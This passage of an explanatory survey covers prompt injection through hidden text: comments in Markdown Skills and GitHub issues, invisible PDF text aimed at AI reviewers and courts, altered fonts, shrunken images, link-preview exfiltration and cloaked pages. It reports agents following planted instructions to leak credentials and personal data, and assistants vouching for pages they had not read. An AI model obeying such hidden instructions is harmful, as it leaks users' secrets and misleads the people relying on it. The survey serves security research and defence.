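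These tests did not involve a language model, but they matter for LLM applications because a common safeguard is to show a person the content before a model acts on it. If the text displayed depends on the program and on the email's position in a thread, the person may approve different words from those the model receives, even though nobody has edited the email.

### Comments in Markdown files

Markdown is a way to format text with symbols, such as asterisks for emphasis. The code-hosting site GitHub uses it for project descriptions, issues and discussions, and developers use it to write instructions for coding agents. Software converts it to HTML for display. Markdown files can also contain HTML comments, which stay in the file but aren't visible when it is displayed.

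Developers use these comments for notes to one another, and an application can keep them out of the model's context. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the coding agent Claude Code removes most comments from a project's instruction file, CLAUDE.md, before adding it to the context. But the comments remain if Claude opens the same file with its file-reading tool.

*When Skills Lie* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of a hidden comment in a Skill, a file that describes the tools an agent can use and the procedures it should follow. A developer may see nothing wrong in the formatted version and install the Skill, but the agent reads the raw file, including the comment. The researchers added a comment to the end of a copy of a legitimate code-formatting Skill. The comment contained instructions to list the computer's environment variables, which often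 contain passwords and access keys, to read files containing credentials, and to send data to an outside address.

They gave each version to two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air, with an ordinary request to format some code. They counted an attack as successful if the model's reply contained a call to any of the three tools the comment asked for. With the clean Skill, both models asked for the file or code to format, and neither mentioned these tools. Both proposed at least one of the tools when the Skill included the hidden comment.

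The defence had two layers. The first was a short instruction to treat all Skills as untrusted, not to read or send sensitive data without the user's permission, and to report suspicious hidden instructions. The second, outside the model, blocked access to sensitive files and environment variables. With the defence in place, neither model proposed the tools, and both wrote that they would ignore the hidden instructions. The short instruction probably caused this result, because the second layer stops a tool call only after the model proposes it and would not have changed what the model wrote.

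The paper gives only a yes or no for each model and condition, so it shows that the attack and the defence can work but not how often. The test also stopped at the model's proposals and did not run the tools. The defence doesn't settle how a model should use Skills, which exist to give it instructions. A model that treats every Skill as untrusted still has to decide which instructions to follow. Wang and colleagues recommend treating Skills as guidance that ranks below the system's safety rules, and they recommend that applications either remove hidden content or let people review the exact text the model will receive.

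### The GitHub Copilot case

Several of GitHub's Copilot AI coding tools have read hidden comments. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* reports that in 2025 Omer Mayraz of Legit Security used hidden comments to control Copilot Chat's replies and obtain access keys from private projects. In 2026 GitHub fixed another flaw, found by Roi Nisimi of Orca Security, in which Copilot treated a hidden comment as a prompt, according to AlgeriaTech's *A New Class of Developer Tool Exploitation*.

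The best-documented case is part of "Comment and Control", which security researcher Aonan Guan published in April 2026 after working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control* (2026) reproduces his account. The case involves Copilot's coding agent, which takes on a GitHub issue and proposes code changes in a pull request. Guan wrote an issue with a harmless visible request and hid further instructions in a comment. Someone with authority over the project, who saw only the harmless request, then had to assign the issue to Copilot. The agent followed the hidden instructions and put credentials from its working environment into the pull request, where the attacker could collect them.

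GitHub requires a person to review the agent's work before it becomes part of a project. This review would stop a harmful code change, but here the leak happened as soon as the pull request appeared. GitHub had also set up three protections against credential theft for the agent, and Guan got past all of them.

The same disclosure describes attacks that used visible injected text against two other agents, Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review and Google's Gemini CLI Action. Those agents start automatically when someone submits an issue or pull request, so the attacker didn't need to hide the text from anyone. In the Copilot case, a person had to assign the task, and hiding the comment made that likely.

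GitHub first closed Guan's report, calling the problem "a known issue" that it could not reproduce. After he sent more evidence, GitHub reopened the report and paid him $500 in March 2026. GitHub called the exposure of credentials a known architectural limitation and said it was exploring ways to restrict it. Anthropic blocked one of the tools its agent had used, and Google added warnings to its agent's instructions. Guan objects in SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* that both agents kept more access than they needed. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* points out that none of the three companies published a security advisory. People running older versions may therefore not know that they are at risk.

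It is unclear why the comment reached Copilot. In its security principles for agents, GitHub says that everything guiding an agent should be visible to the person who starts it, and that it attempts to remove masked text. In its documentation, as of April 2026, GitHub also says that it does not pass HTML comments in issues to the coding agent. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) had found in August 2025 that the agent's input contained no such comments, although it did contain other hidden markup. Perhaps the filter missed one route into the agent, or GitHub changed it between these dates. GitHub's final reply to Guan, as he quotes it, addresses the exposed credentials but does not mention the comment.

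Microsoft found hidden comments among real-world prompt injection attempts in public GitHub projects that use AI agents from several vendors. It believes one attacker was using a copy of a large open-source project to test which instructions worked. It advises developers never to combine three abilities in one AI workflow: reading untrusted content, accessing secrets or sensitive systems, and making changes or communicating externally.

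## PDFs, fonts and images that people and machines read differently

A developer who distrusts a Markdown file can open it in a plain text editor and read the comments. PDFs are much harder to check this way because the raw file is largely compressed data and drawing commands. Most people treat a PDF like a printed page and assume it contains only what they can see.

### What a PDF stores

A PDF page is a list of drawing instructions that select a font and size, move to a pair of coordinates, and draw characters there. Because the coordinates determine where text appears, the file does not have to store it in reading order. The heading at the top of a page may come last in the file.

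A PDF viewer follows all the instructions in the file and displays the result. An extraction tool collects the characters and may ignore most of what determines how they look. As on a web page, hidden text may be white on white, tiny, transparent or underneath a picture. Murray also describes ways to hide text that are specific to PDFs. Each piece of text has a rendering mode, which tells the viewer whether to fill in the letters, outline them or do neither. Text that is neither filled nor outlined is invisible, but a reader can still select it. A PDF can also have layers that the viewer switches on or off, and page boundaries that leave some text outside the visible area.

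These features have ordinary uses. A scanned document is a photograph of a page, so scanning software often adds an invisible copy of the words to make it searchable. An application that discarded all invisible text would lose every word of such a scan.

Extraction tools also differ in what text they extract. According to Murray, the common program pdftotext skips layers that are switched off and text outside the page's outermost boundary, but ChatGPT could read both. If a company checks a PDF with one tool and prepares it for a model with another, it may approve text that differs from the model input.

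### Hidden notes to AI reviewers

The best-known cases of hidden text in PDFs come from peer review. In July 2025 Nikkei reported that 17 papers on the preprint server arXiv contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. The papers came from 14 institutions in eight countries, and most were in computer science, according to Crouse's *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments* (2025). Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* shows a reader revealing one of these instructions by selecting the white text with a cursor.

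*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) sorts the instructions hidden in manuscripts by type. Ten asked for a positive review, and some of these told the model not to mention faults. Three gave the model an outline for the review, listing strengths to praise, such as novelty and rigour, and minor weaknesses, such as the clarity of the writing.

The instructions were easier to find on arXiv than they would have been at a conference. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) explains that arXiv encourages authors to upload their papers' source files and lets anyone download them, while conferences receive only the PDF. Anyone who reads the source can see the commands that turn the text white and shrink it. The post also says that some authors began hiding instructions because they believed reviewers were already using LLMs to judge their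 work, a motive other than simple cheating.

It is less clear how much these instructions helped. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a simple test of one of them, in which the model mentioned the paper's weaknesses despite the instruction not to and rated the paper very highly with or without the hidden text. Keuper (2025) reached a similar conclusion on a larger scale in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, using 1,000 reviews of papers from a 2024 machine learning conference. Simple injections raised acceptance to as much as 100%, but many models recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time even without them. A high acceptance rate alone is therefore poor evidence that an injection worked, because the model may have accepted nearly every paper anyway.

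*Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing* (2025) measured how hidden instructions change AI-written reviews. The researchers hid equivalent instructions in four languages in about 500 papers that a leading conference had accepted. The English, Japanese and Chinese versions substantially changed the model's scores and decisions, while the Arabic version had little or no effect. A filter that looks only for English phrases would therefore miss the Japanese and Chinese versions.

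The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) learned of the practice after choosing its papers for 2025, and found a handful of cases among those it had accepted. It did not reject them, because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel. But in a statement added to its *Publication Ethics* in July 2025, ICML called hidden text meant to get a favourable review scientific misconduct. ICML had already forbidden reviewers to write reviews with LLMs, so authors could argue that their instructions should never have reached an LLM. In the statement, ICML compared this to bribery, where an author is guilty of offering a bribe even though the reviewer is not supposed to take it.

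### Conferences that hide instructions of their own

The same statement allowed hidden text for detecting whether a reviewer has used an LLM. In 2026, ICML used this method on every submission. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain that reviewers worked under one of two policies. The first banned LLMs, and ICML assigned it only to reviewers who had chosen it or said either policy was fine. The second allowed LLMs for understanding papers and polishing reviews.

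The organisers made a list of 170,000 phrases, chose two at random for each paper, and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any LLM to include both in its review. The chance of picking a given pair was below one in ten billion, so a review was very unlikely to contain both by coincidence. A person also checked each match, since an honest reviewer might have noticed the hidden text and mentioned it.

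The method caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs. ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of those reviewers, who were reviewing as a condition of submitting a paper. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, but they make no such claim about the reviews they missed. The trick was publicly known for nearly the whole review period, and it probably caught only people who gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted in the reply.

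The more important result for prompt injection is that most leading models followed the hidden instruction over 80% of the time in tests shortly before the submission deadline. The instruction was to make a small addition to work that the user wanted anyway, as with the hidden text in Aiersilan and colleagues' school assignments, and a model that refuses to leak a password may still add a phrase to a review.

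The neural network conference NeurIPS copied the approach in 2026, and some reviewers objected. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer says he sometimes converts papers to Word documents, and this revealed some of the hidden text. He assumed the authors had planted it and at first rejected the paper. He changed his mind after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading a discussion online. Auer thinks other papers may have been harmed in the same way. NeurIPS said it was telling reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise the papers. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, reported overwhelming support from researchers tired of AI-written reviews.

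ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids authors to attempt any prompt injection. The conference can defend its own hidden instructions because they are meant to catch careless reviewers, but neither the model nor a reviewer can tell from the file who inserted an instruction or why. This detection method also depends on the weakness that dishonest authors exploit, so conferences will lose it if developers train models to ignore hidden text in documents.

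### White space in a court filing

The same trick has now been used in a court filing. On 24 July 2026 Matthew Elliott, who was suing the New York Bariatric Group without a lawyer, filed a motion in a Connecticut court with tiny white text under the heading and at the end. The text contained instructions for any AI model to agree with the filing and help overturn a clerk's earlier decision against him. Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026) reports that Judge Walter Spader noticed odd stretches of white space while reading the case on paper.

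The court warned Elliott on 31 July and called a hearing. He then hid more text, including a link to a cartoon clip and a greeting in which he hoped the reader could not see it. He told Judge Spader that the original instructions were an audit of the court's AI systems and that the later messages were a joke. Spader did not believe him, and on 6 August withdrew his permission to file electronically, so Elliott can continue his case only on paper.

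The hidden text had no effect on any ruling, because the court does not use AI to review filings. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes Spader as saying the wrong lay "in the attempt". The judge compared the text to a private message to the court, which the other side would have no chance to answer. Elliott defended himself in an email to Koebler (2026, *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*), arguing that the instruction would either go unnoticed or reveal that the court was using AI. His argument overlooks the opposing lawyers, who also receive every filing and may well ask a model to summarise it.

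Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) reports that Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge, had warned of this tactic about a year earlier. He pointed out that a summarising tool reads a brief's full text layer, so one party could give the court's software guidance that the judge never sees.

Spader found no American precedent and cited a Brazilian labour court instead. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* reports that the court's own AI flagged a hidden request for only superficial scrutiny, and that the lawyers were fined about $16,000. On 1 October 2026, Maia's *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* reported that Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court, had fined another lawyer 5,000 reais for prompt injection. Detection in the Connecticut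 case depended on a judge who read on paper and noticed a gap. The detected cases do not show how many filings with hidden text have passed unnoticed.

### A sixth algebra problem

The authors and litigants in these cases wanted a result they were not entitled to. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, November 2026) describes a case in which the hidden requests were innocent. Howard helped prepare two versions of a school algebra quiz that looked the same on the page, with five problems and an optional challenge. The second version also contained invisible text, including a sixth problem, an ordinary quadratic equation. Other hidden text included requests for an AI solver to identify itself, provide a cryptographic signature, and repeat a phrase connected with the film *The Shining*.

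The experimenters gave each version to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a new session and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. Both assistants solved the five problems and the challenge in the ordinary quiz. With the altered quiz, both also solved the sixth problem correctly. Neither supplied the signature or the phrase, or visibly answered the question about its identity. The hidden text also put two of the visible problems in the wrong order, but both assistants followed the order on the page.

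Both assistants also mentioned the discrepancy. Claude wrote that it had found the extra problem only in the file's stored text and had solved it for completeness. Codex wrote that it treated notes addressed to AI as part of the document, not as instructions, and then solved the problem anyway.

Codex's rule is sensible, but it did not cover this case because the sixth problem was not addressed to an AI and contained no command to ignore anyone. It looked like the rest of the quiz, which the user had asked the assistant to answer. To leave it out, an assistant would have had to decide that the printed page, not the text in the file, defined the assignment. A filter that searches for suspicious commands would have missed the problem because it contained only algebra.

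It is debatable whether the assistants did anything wrong. The teacher might have hidden the problem by accident and been glad to have the answer, and a teacher who reads Claude's note can delete the extra answer. But Howard objects that the extra work came from the file, not the user. This matters more when the output triggers actions before anyone reads it, such as a payment for each item on a list. An extra item could then do harm without looking like an attack, and a note in the output would come too late.

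Howard ran each version only once per assistant and could not see how either product processed the PDF, so he offers no failure rate. But the results fit those from ICML and from Aiersilan and colleagues, in which models usually complied when the hidden request was compatible with the user's. The assistants were much more cautious with hidden commands than with hidden text that gave them more of the same work.

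### Fonts that display one letter and store another

White text leaves a blank space that a careful reader may notice, as Spader did. An altered font can fill that space by displaying the hidden text as something else. A font file contains a table that links each character code to a glyph. Normally the code for "a" leads to the shape of an "a", but the table can link it to any other shape, and many websites use this to draw icons. The reader sees the glyphs, while software that extracts text gets the codes. *PDF Mirage* used this difference in 2017 to deceive search engines and plagiarism detectors.

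In *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used such fonts to hide instructions from people but not from models. In the first of two scenarios, a user asked one of six OpenAI or Anthropic models about a web page or PDF containing hidden text meant to make the answer repeat a company slogan or a political view. Attacks using the slogan succeeded in 70% of trials with PDFs and 47% with web pages. Those using the political view succeeded in 63% with PDFs and 20% with web pages. A single copy of the hidden text worked only 10% of the time, but repeating it raised the rate to as much as 50%.

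GPT-4.1 was the most susceptible, at 77% for slogans and 80% for political text, while two older Claude models had rates of 50% and 39%. Xiong and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to manipulate in this way. The comparison is weak evidence for that because the models also came from different companies and were trained differently.

The second scenario tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet would leak personal information that the user had mentioned earlier in the conversation. The user had connected the model to Gmail and allowed it to send messages without asking each time. A document contained a hidden instruction to email the information to the attacker. The researchers ran 60 trials for each type of information and condition.

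| Information | Plain request | Plain request, after the user had sent a legitimate email | Disguised request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 50% | 75% | 92% |
| Ages | 67% | 97% | 100% |
| Phone numbers | 43% | 70% | 90% |
| Locations | 30% | 63% | 87% |
| Social Security numbers | 0% | Generally refused | 20% |
| Credit card numbers | 0% | Generally refused | 30% |

The disguised requests gave the model a harmless-sounding reason to send the information. In the paper's regression, only the sensitivity of the information had a statistically significant effect, not the wording or the earlier email, although the differences look large. The model's caution about card numbers is real protection, but a 30% failure rate is high for a leak this damaging.

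These rates are for models from 2024 and 2025, and they measure how readily the models obeyed, not how much the font contributed. The altered fonts hide the instructions from human readers, and none of the 60 antivirus products the researchers tested flagged the fonts.

### When the assistant reads the harmless version

In December 2025, the browser security company LayerX reversed the arrangement with a test page whose dangerous instructions were readable on the screen but not in the file. The page presented the instructions as a way to find a secret in a video game, but following them would give an attacker control of the visitor's computer. The file stored them as apparent gibberish, which an altered font displayed as readable text. Most of the stored text was harmless fan fiction about the game, which visitors couldn't see.

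LayerX asked 11 assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, whether the page was safe. All said it was, and many encouraged the user to follow the steps. These assistants read a page's HTML without rendering it. An agent that works from screenshots might have seen the instructions, but LayerX did not test any such agents.

LayerX describes the technique as useful for prompt injection, but no model followed planted instructions in this demonstration. The page deceived the user, and the assistant made the deception more convincing by vouching for text it had not read.

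Most of the companies declined to treat the reported problem as a security flaw. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the makers of the Dia browser said the report was outside the scope of their reward programmes. Perplexity called the problem a known limitation of language models and compared it to reading bad advice on a website. Google first gave the report a high priority, then closed it in January 2026 because the scenario relied too much on social engineering. Microsoft accepted the report and, according to LayerX, was the only company to address the problem fully.

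The companies are right that the attack fails unless a person chooses to run the commands. But the user in this scenario had doubts and followed security advice by asking for a second opinion. LayerX sells browser security, so it has an interest in making the problem sound serious. Still, one of its recommendations would take little effort to follow: an assistant that has not rendered a page, or can't examine its fonts, should avoid telling the user that the page is safe.

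### Faint text and shrunken images

An application can avoid many of these problems by giving the model an image of the page. Harris Beach Murtha warns that optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text from images, also picks up white text on a white background. This is doubtful when the text matches the background exactly, because the letters don't show up in the image. But when Murray was building his detector for hidden text, his OCR software could read letters one shade away from pure white, which a person would not notice.

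The browser company Brave demonstrated the same weakness in AI browsers in October 2025. Perplexity's Comet let users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. Brave's researchers put text on a page in a colour close to the background, and Comet extracted it from the screenshot and treated it as instructions. The user and Comet had the same image, but Comet distinguished the colours better.

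The user and the model may see different versions of a large image. Many applications shrink images before sending them to the model, to save computing time or fit the model's limits. Shrinking replaces groups of pixels with single new ones, which can remove fine patterns and create others. In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits showed that an attacker can prepare an image that looks harmless at full size but contains readable text after shrinking. The researchers used this technique against several Google products. In one demonstration, the command-line version of Gemini sent data from a user's calendar to an outside address.

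That demonstration required a setting that let the model use outside tools without approval. Google replied that the behaviour was not a vulnerability in the program's default configuration, where the user would have to confirm the action. Confirmation limits the damage, but the user still isn't shown why the model is trying to send the data. Trail of Bits recommended that applications avoid shrinking images where possible, and otherwise show the user the version the model will receive.

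## Link previews and pages that differ for automated visitors

A user sees a link as an address or a small preview card, while the page behind it may contain thousands of words. Chat applications such as Slack, Teams and Telegram fetch the page to make the card. This fetch can bring outside text to a model and send a user's private data to a stranger's server.

### How a chat application builds a preview

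When someone posts a link in a chat, the application usually adds a card with the page's title, a short description and an image. Developers call this a link preview, or unfurling. Stivala and Pellegrino (2020), in *Deceptive Previews*, studied the cards of ten social networks and ten messaging apps. Usually the application's server requests the page, because browsers by default stop one website's code from reading pages on another. The server then looks in the page's HTML for metadata where the owner suggests a title, description and image.

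Slack's *Unfurling links in messages* describes a similar process. Unless the sender has turned previews off, Slack's servers fetch every address in a message to find out whether it leads to text, an image, a video or audio. A company can also install a Slack app that supplies the preview cards for the company's domains, and the app can write a card from its own records without fetching the page.

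A link's preview may differ from the page it leads to. Stivala and Pellegrino could give a malicious page a harmless-looking preview on Facebook, Xing, Plurk and Slack just by changing the page's content. They judged that the result would fool even experienced users. On the other 16 platforms they tested, an attacker also needed to register a domain. Only Twitter and LinkedIn blocked known malicious links, and redirects got past both checks. The tests date from 2019, so these platforms may have changed since.

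### When preview text reaches the model

If an application adds text fetched from a page to the model input, the model may read words that the user never saw. Attackers could realistically use the metadata behind a link preview, since Khodayari and colleagues found injected instructions in page metadata on the public web.

Few products document whether they pass this text on. OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can talk to through messaging apps, has code that finds the links in an incoming message, runs a tool on them and adds the tool's output to the context. The person who posted the link may see only a card or a bare address.

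Other documentation is less clear about whether the model receives preview cards. Anthropic's *Using Claude in Slack* says that Claude can read the last 20 messages, including any shared files, when someone mentions it in a channel, and the last 50 when someone mentions it in a thread. The document does not mention preview cards. Slack attaches the card to the message, so an application could easily pass on both, but this does not show that Claude receives the card.

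No published study seems to measure how often models follow instructions that arrive through a link preview. The closest evidence is Verma and Yadav's test, in which models sometimes followed instructions in a page's metadata when the application supplied the whole HTML file. Developers can check their own product by posting a link and inspecting the exact text the model receives.

### When a preview sends data out

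There is much better evidence for the opposite risk, that link previews send private information out of a conversation. A web address can contain data, and the site's owner can read the requested addresses in the server's logs. An injected instruction might make a model write a link that includes private information. If the application previews links, it requests the address as soon as the message appears, so the information leaves the conversation without the user having to click.

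Rehberger described this risk in a 2023 Embrace The Red post, *Don't blindly trust LLM responses. Threats to chatbots*. He had built a chatbot for Discord and found that it could summarise the conversation and put the summary in a link, which Discord then fetched. His server logs from 7 April 2023 also record automatic requests from Skype, Slack, Telegram, Signal and Teams. Telegram and Signal requested longer and longer pieces of the same address, apparently while he was still typing it.

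He thought the impact was probably limited unless an attacker's text could enter the chat, which can happen through web searches or pasted text. The post includes a small demonstration, with lines telling any AI that reads the page to announce a successful injection and talk like the Doge meme.

In August 2024, Rehberger returned to the problem in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* on Embrace The Red, this time with a fix for Slack apps. Developers can turn off link previews when the app posts a message. The risk was still not widely known. Simon Willison, a software developer who often writes about prompt injection, linked to the article and called the risk one he "hadn't thought about before" (2024).

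A year later, the problem turned up in Anthropic's Slack server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to other programs. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34072 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, an agent that used the server to process untrusted text could post a link containing sensitive data, and Slack would fetch the link. Anthropic had already deprecated the server. Rehberger rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10 in Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* and suggested a patch that turns off previews for both posts and replies.

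### PromptArmor's tests

In February 2026 the security company PromptArmor invited people to test agents in their own messaging apps. As PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* explains, a test website recorded each preview request and any data it contained. Participants could report which combinations of agent and app had produced a request and which had not.

PromptArmor published the overall results as charts. Its text covers only OpenClaw on Telegram, which fetched links by default and stopped sending data to the test site once the user turned previews off. Apostol's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* also names Teams with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Slack with certain bots. The most detailed written list is in Intelligibberish's *Link Previews Are Leaking Your Data to AI Agents Without a Click*, a secondary account on a blog.

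| Messaging app | Agent | Reported result | Written account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | OpenClaw, default settings | Unsafe fetch | PromptArmor |
| Telegram | OpenClaw, previews off | No data sent | PromptArmor |
| Microsoft Teams | Copilot Studio | Unsafe fetch | Apostol; Intelligibberish |
| Discord | OpenClaw | Unsafe fetch | Intelligibberish |
| Discord | BoltBot | Unsafe fetch | Intelligibberish |
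| Slack | Cursor's Slack bot | Unsafe fetch | Intelligibberish |
| Snapchat | SnapAI | Unsafe fetch | Intelligibberish |

According to Intelligibberish, Teams with Copilot Studio accounted for the largest share of the unsafe fetches, possibly because more people tested it. Participants chose what to test and identified the agents themselves, so the results show that a pair of app and agent can make an unsafe fetch but not how often it does. The results also do not measure how easily an injected instruction could make each agent write such a link.

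The results are for pairs of messaging app and agent because the app makes the preview request, while the agent's developer decides whether to use any setting that prevents it. PromptArmor wants messaging apps to offer such settings, including channels where previews are always off, and agent developers to use them.

### The Teams preview service in EchoLeak

A preview service can leak data even when nobody posts a link in a chat. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study by Reddy and Gujral, describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails, files and chats. An outsider could send an employee an email containing injected instructions. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering a later question, the assistant could put private data in the address of an image in its reply. The employee's program would load the image without a click.

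Microsoft's Copilot web page used a content security policy, a list of places from which the browser may load material, to block images from unknown sites. But the list included a Teams address that fetches outside images for link previews, as a Microsoft employee quoted by SC Media explained. The browser contacted only this approved address, and the Teams service then contacted the attacker's server.

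Besides exploiting the preview service, the email got past Microsoft's detector for injected instructions and its removal of outside links, as Reddy and Gujral describe. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, and there was no sign that anyone had exploited it against real users. In 2026 Microsoft fixed another Copilot flaw in which a different trusted service made the outside request, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

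### Turning previews off or limiting what they fetch

Slack lets an app turn off previews for each message, with one setting for text pages and another for media. Both must be off to stop Slack from fetching the link. Slack advises developers to consider turning both off for messages written by an LLM. According to Slack's documentation, all links get previews by default, but one of its examples shows a text link that gets none, so it is safer to set both explicitly.

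Turning off link previews removes the title, description and image that help readers decide whether to open a harmless link. This is a modest loss for security, since a preview can misrepresent its page. The model can still write a link that contains private data, and if the user clicks it, the data will be sent to the linked site.

An application can instead restrict which addresses it fetches. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check on links that ChatGPT is about to load automatically. OpenAI compares the exact address with an index of public pages, built by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations. An address that a model has assembled from someone's private data is unlikely to be in the index. If there is no match, OpenAI either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from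 the conversation.

OpenAI considered a list of trusted websites insufficient because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere. Redirects had also defeated the link checks that Stivala and Pellegrino tested. A strict list would also produce many false positives, and people may learn to click through constant warnings. EchoLeak exposed a related weakness, because the approved Teams address could fetch material from sites not on the list.

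Checking exact addresses can also fail for pages the user wants the assistant to open, because a new page or a document shared through a private link may be missing from the index. The check covers only requests that OpenAI's own systems make, so it does not apply when a bot built on an OpenAI model posts a link in Slack and Slack's server fetches the preview.

Anthropic uses a different rule for its web fetch tool. Willison reports in *Claude API* that Claude can fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. This prevents the model from adding private data to an address and then fetching it, but it also prevents the model from opening a page whose address it has correctly guessed. Willison had hoped the tool would accept only addresses from the user's own messages, but it also accepts those from earlier searches and fetched pages. Anthropic warns that some risk remains.

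### Sending AI visitors a different page

The preview services in Rehberger's logs identified themselves by name, as do many of the programs that fetch pages for AI assistants. A website can use the name to send them a different page from the one a person receives. Spammers used this technique, called cloaking, on search engines long before LLMs. People who clicked on a cloaked search result at least saw the page served to people, but the user of an AI assistant may read only the assistant's answer.

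With cloaking, a server sends the user and the model different files from the same address, so their versions of the page differ before any text is extracted. Checking the user's copy for white text or altered fonts therefore won't reveal what is in the model's copy.

Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, tested whether cloaking could deliver an injected instruction. He built a website that gave people ordinary software documentation but told AI agents to authenticate themselves with a secret stored on the user's computer. The attack succeeded with all three models he tried in the code editor Cursor, which were Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This was a small test on an internal website, and he does not report the number of trials.

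A cloaked page can also mislead a model without giving it any instructions. In SPLX's *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), researchers asked Atlas to rank five invented job candidates from their online CVs. The site sent AI visitors a version of one candidate's CV with grander job titles and extra leadership claims. She scored 88 out of 100 and came first. When the researchers gave the model the CVs that people saw, she scored 26 and came last.

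The researchers supplied the second set as local files, so the two runs differed in more than the cloaked CV. But the other four candidates received identical scores both times, which suggests that the change to that CV explains the different rankings. SPLX, which sells AI security products, reports one ranking for each version, so the test shows that the method can work but not how reliably.

Name-based cloaking fails if an agent looks like an ordinary visitor. The Columbia Journalism Review's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* reports that Atlas and Comet appear in website logs as normal Chrome sessions. SPLX's site did recognise Atlas, which SPLX describes as using a "retrieval mode". Atlas may identify itself when it fetches a page for ChatGPT but not when it opens one in a tab, which would explain the different results. Sites may also recognise agents in other ways. *Whose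 Agent Are You?* (2026) examines agents' traffic timing, network connections and behaviour in the browser for patterns that could identify them.

### How common cloaking is

According to Digiday, Time magazine converted its web pages to Markdown in June 2026 to make them easier for AI systems to read, then put advertisements in the versions it sends to these systems. The advertisements are questions and answers about a brand, labeled as sponsored. API Evangelist (2026) reports that about a quarter of the Markdown pages contain one, and that people and Google's search crawler receive the normal HTML.

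The label marks the text as advertising for the model, but the user learns this only if the model mentions it. In MarTech's *Time’s AI-only ads may be marketing’s next frontier*, Vincent Schmalbach objects that human readers "have no idea it exists". The practice shows that a legitimate site can give a model persuasive text that readers don't see, though Time has an ordinary commercial reason for doing so and an advertisement is not necessarily a prompt injection.

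To find out how often this happens, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, fetched pages from popular websites in October 2026, requesting each page as an ordinary Chrome browser and under 15 other identities. In the main comparison, only the declared identity changed. Because headlines and advertisements rotate, the researchers fetched each page three times as Chrome to measure the normal variation. In a separate test, the method found 97% of the changes they had planted.

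Requests sent under the name of ChatGPT's fetcher received the same page as Chrome on 74% of sites, a different page on 5% and a refusal on 21%. Many of the differences had nothing to do with AI, since requests under the name of an invented research bot received altered pages on 2.9% of sites, and the rates for AI names were only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points higher.

Text written only for AI systems was even rarer. Chen and colleagues found it on four sites, not counting Markdown versions that a visitor has to request. Two served documentation for coding agents, and one added an introduction for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, included a bank's sponsored text in the page for AI systems, which matches the reports about Time.

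An ordinary web crawl requests each page under one identity, so it can't detect when another visitor would receive something different. Chen and colleagues found that such crawls probably still find most text addressed to AI systems. Their automated search found text apparently addressed to AI systems on 77 sites, and 76 of them showed the same text to browsers. A single crawl would have missed the publisher's special page and some instructions in Markdown versions, but found nearly everything else.

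These figures do not rule out targeted attacks. The study covered mainly popular sites and no more than three pages on each, while an attacker could put a cloaked page on an obscure site and send its address to one person. The researchers also could not make requests from the AI companies' network addresses, which sites use to check whether a fetcher is genuine. Anthropic's real fetcher could load 77% of the pages that had blocked the researchers' imitation of it. A site could show altered text only to verified fetchers, so the measured rate of altered pages is a lower bound.

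The proposed remedies conflict. Zychlinski recommends that agents vary their technical characteristics so that websites can't single them out. Chen and colleagues want agents to prove their identity with signed requests, which would help honest agents avoid refusals but also make them easier to recognise. They therefore suggest that AI search services fetch each page a second time as an ordinary browser and flag any text that appears only in the copy fetched under their own identity. The comparison has to allow for normal changes to a page, because a simple one flagged 7.2% of sites even when both requests came from the same browser.

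## Messages changed after someone has read or approved them

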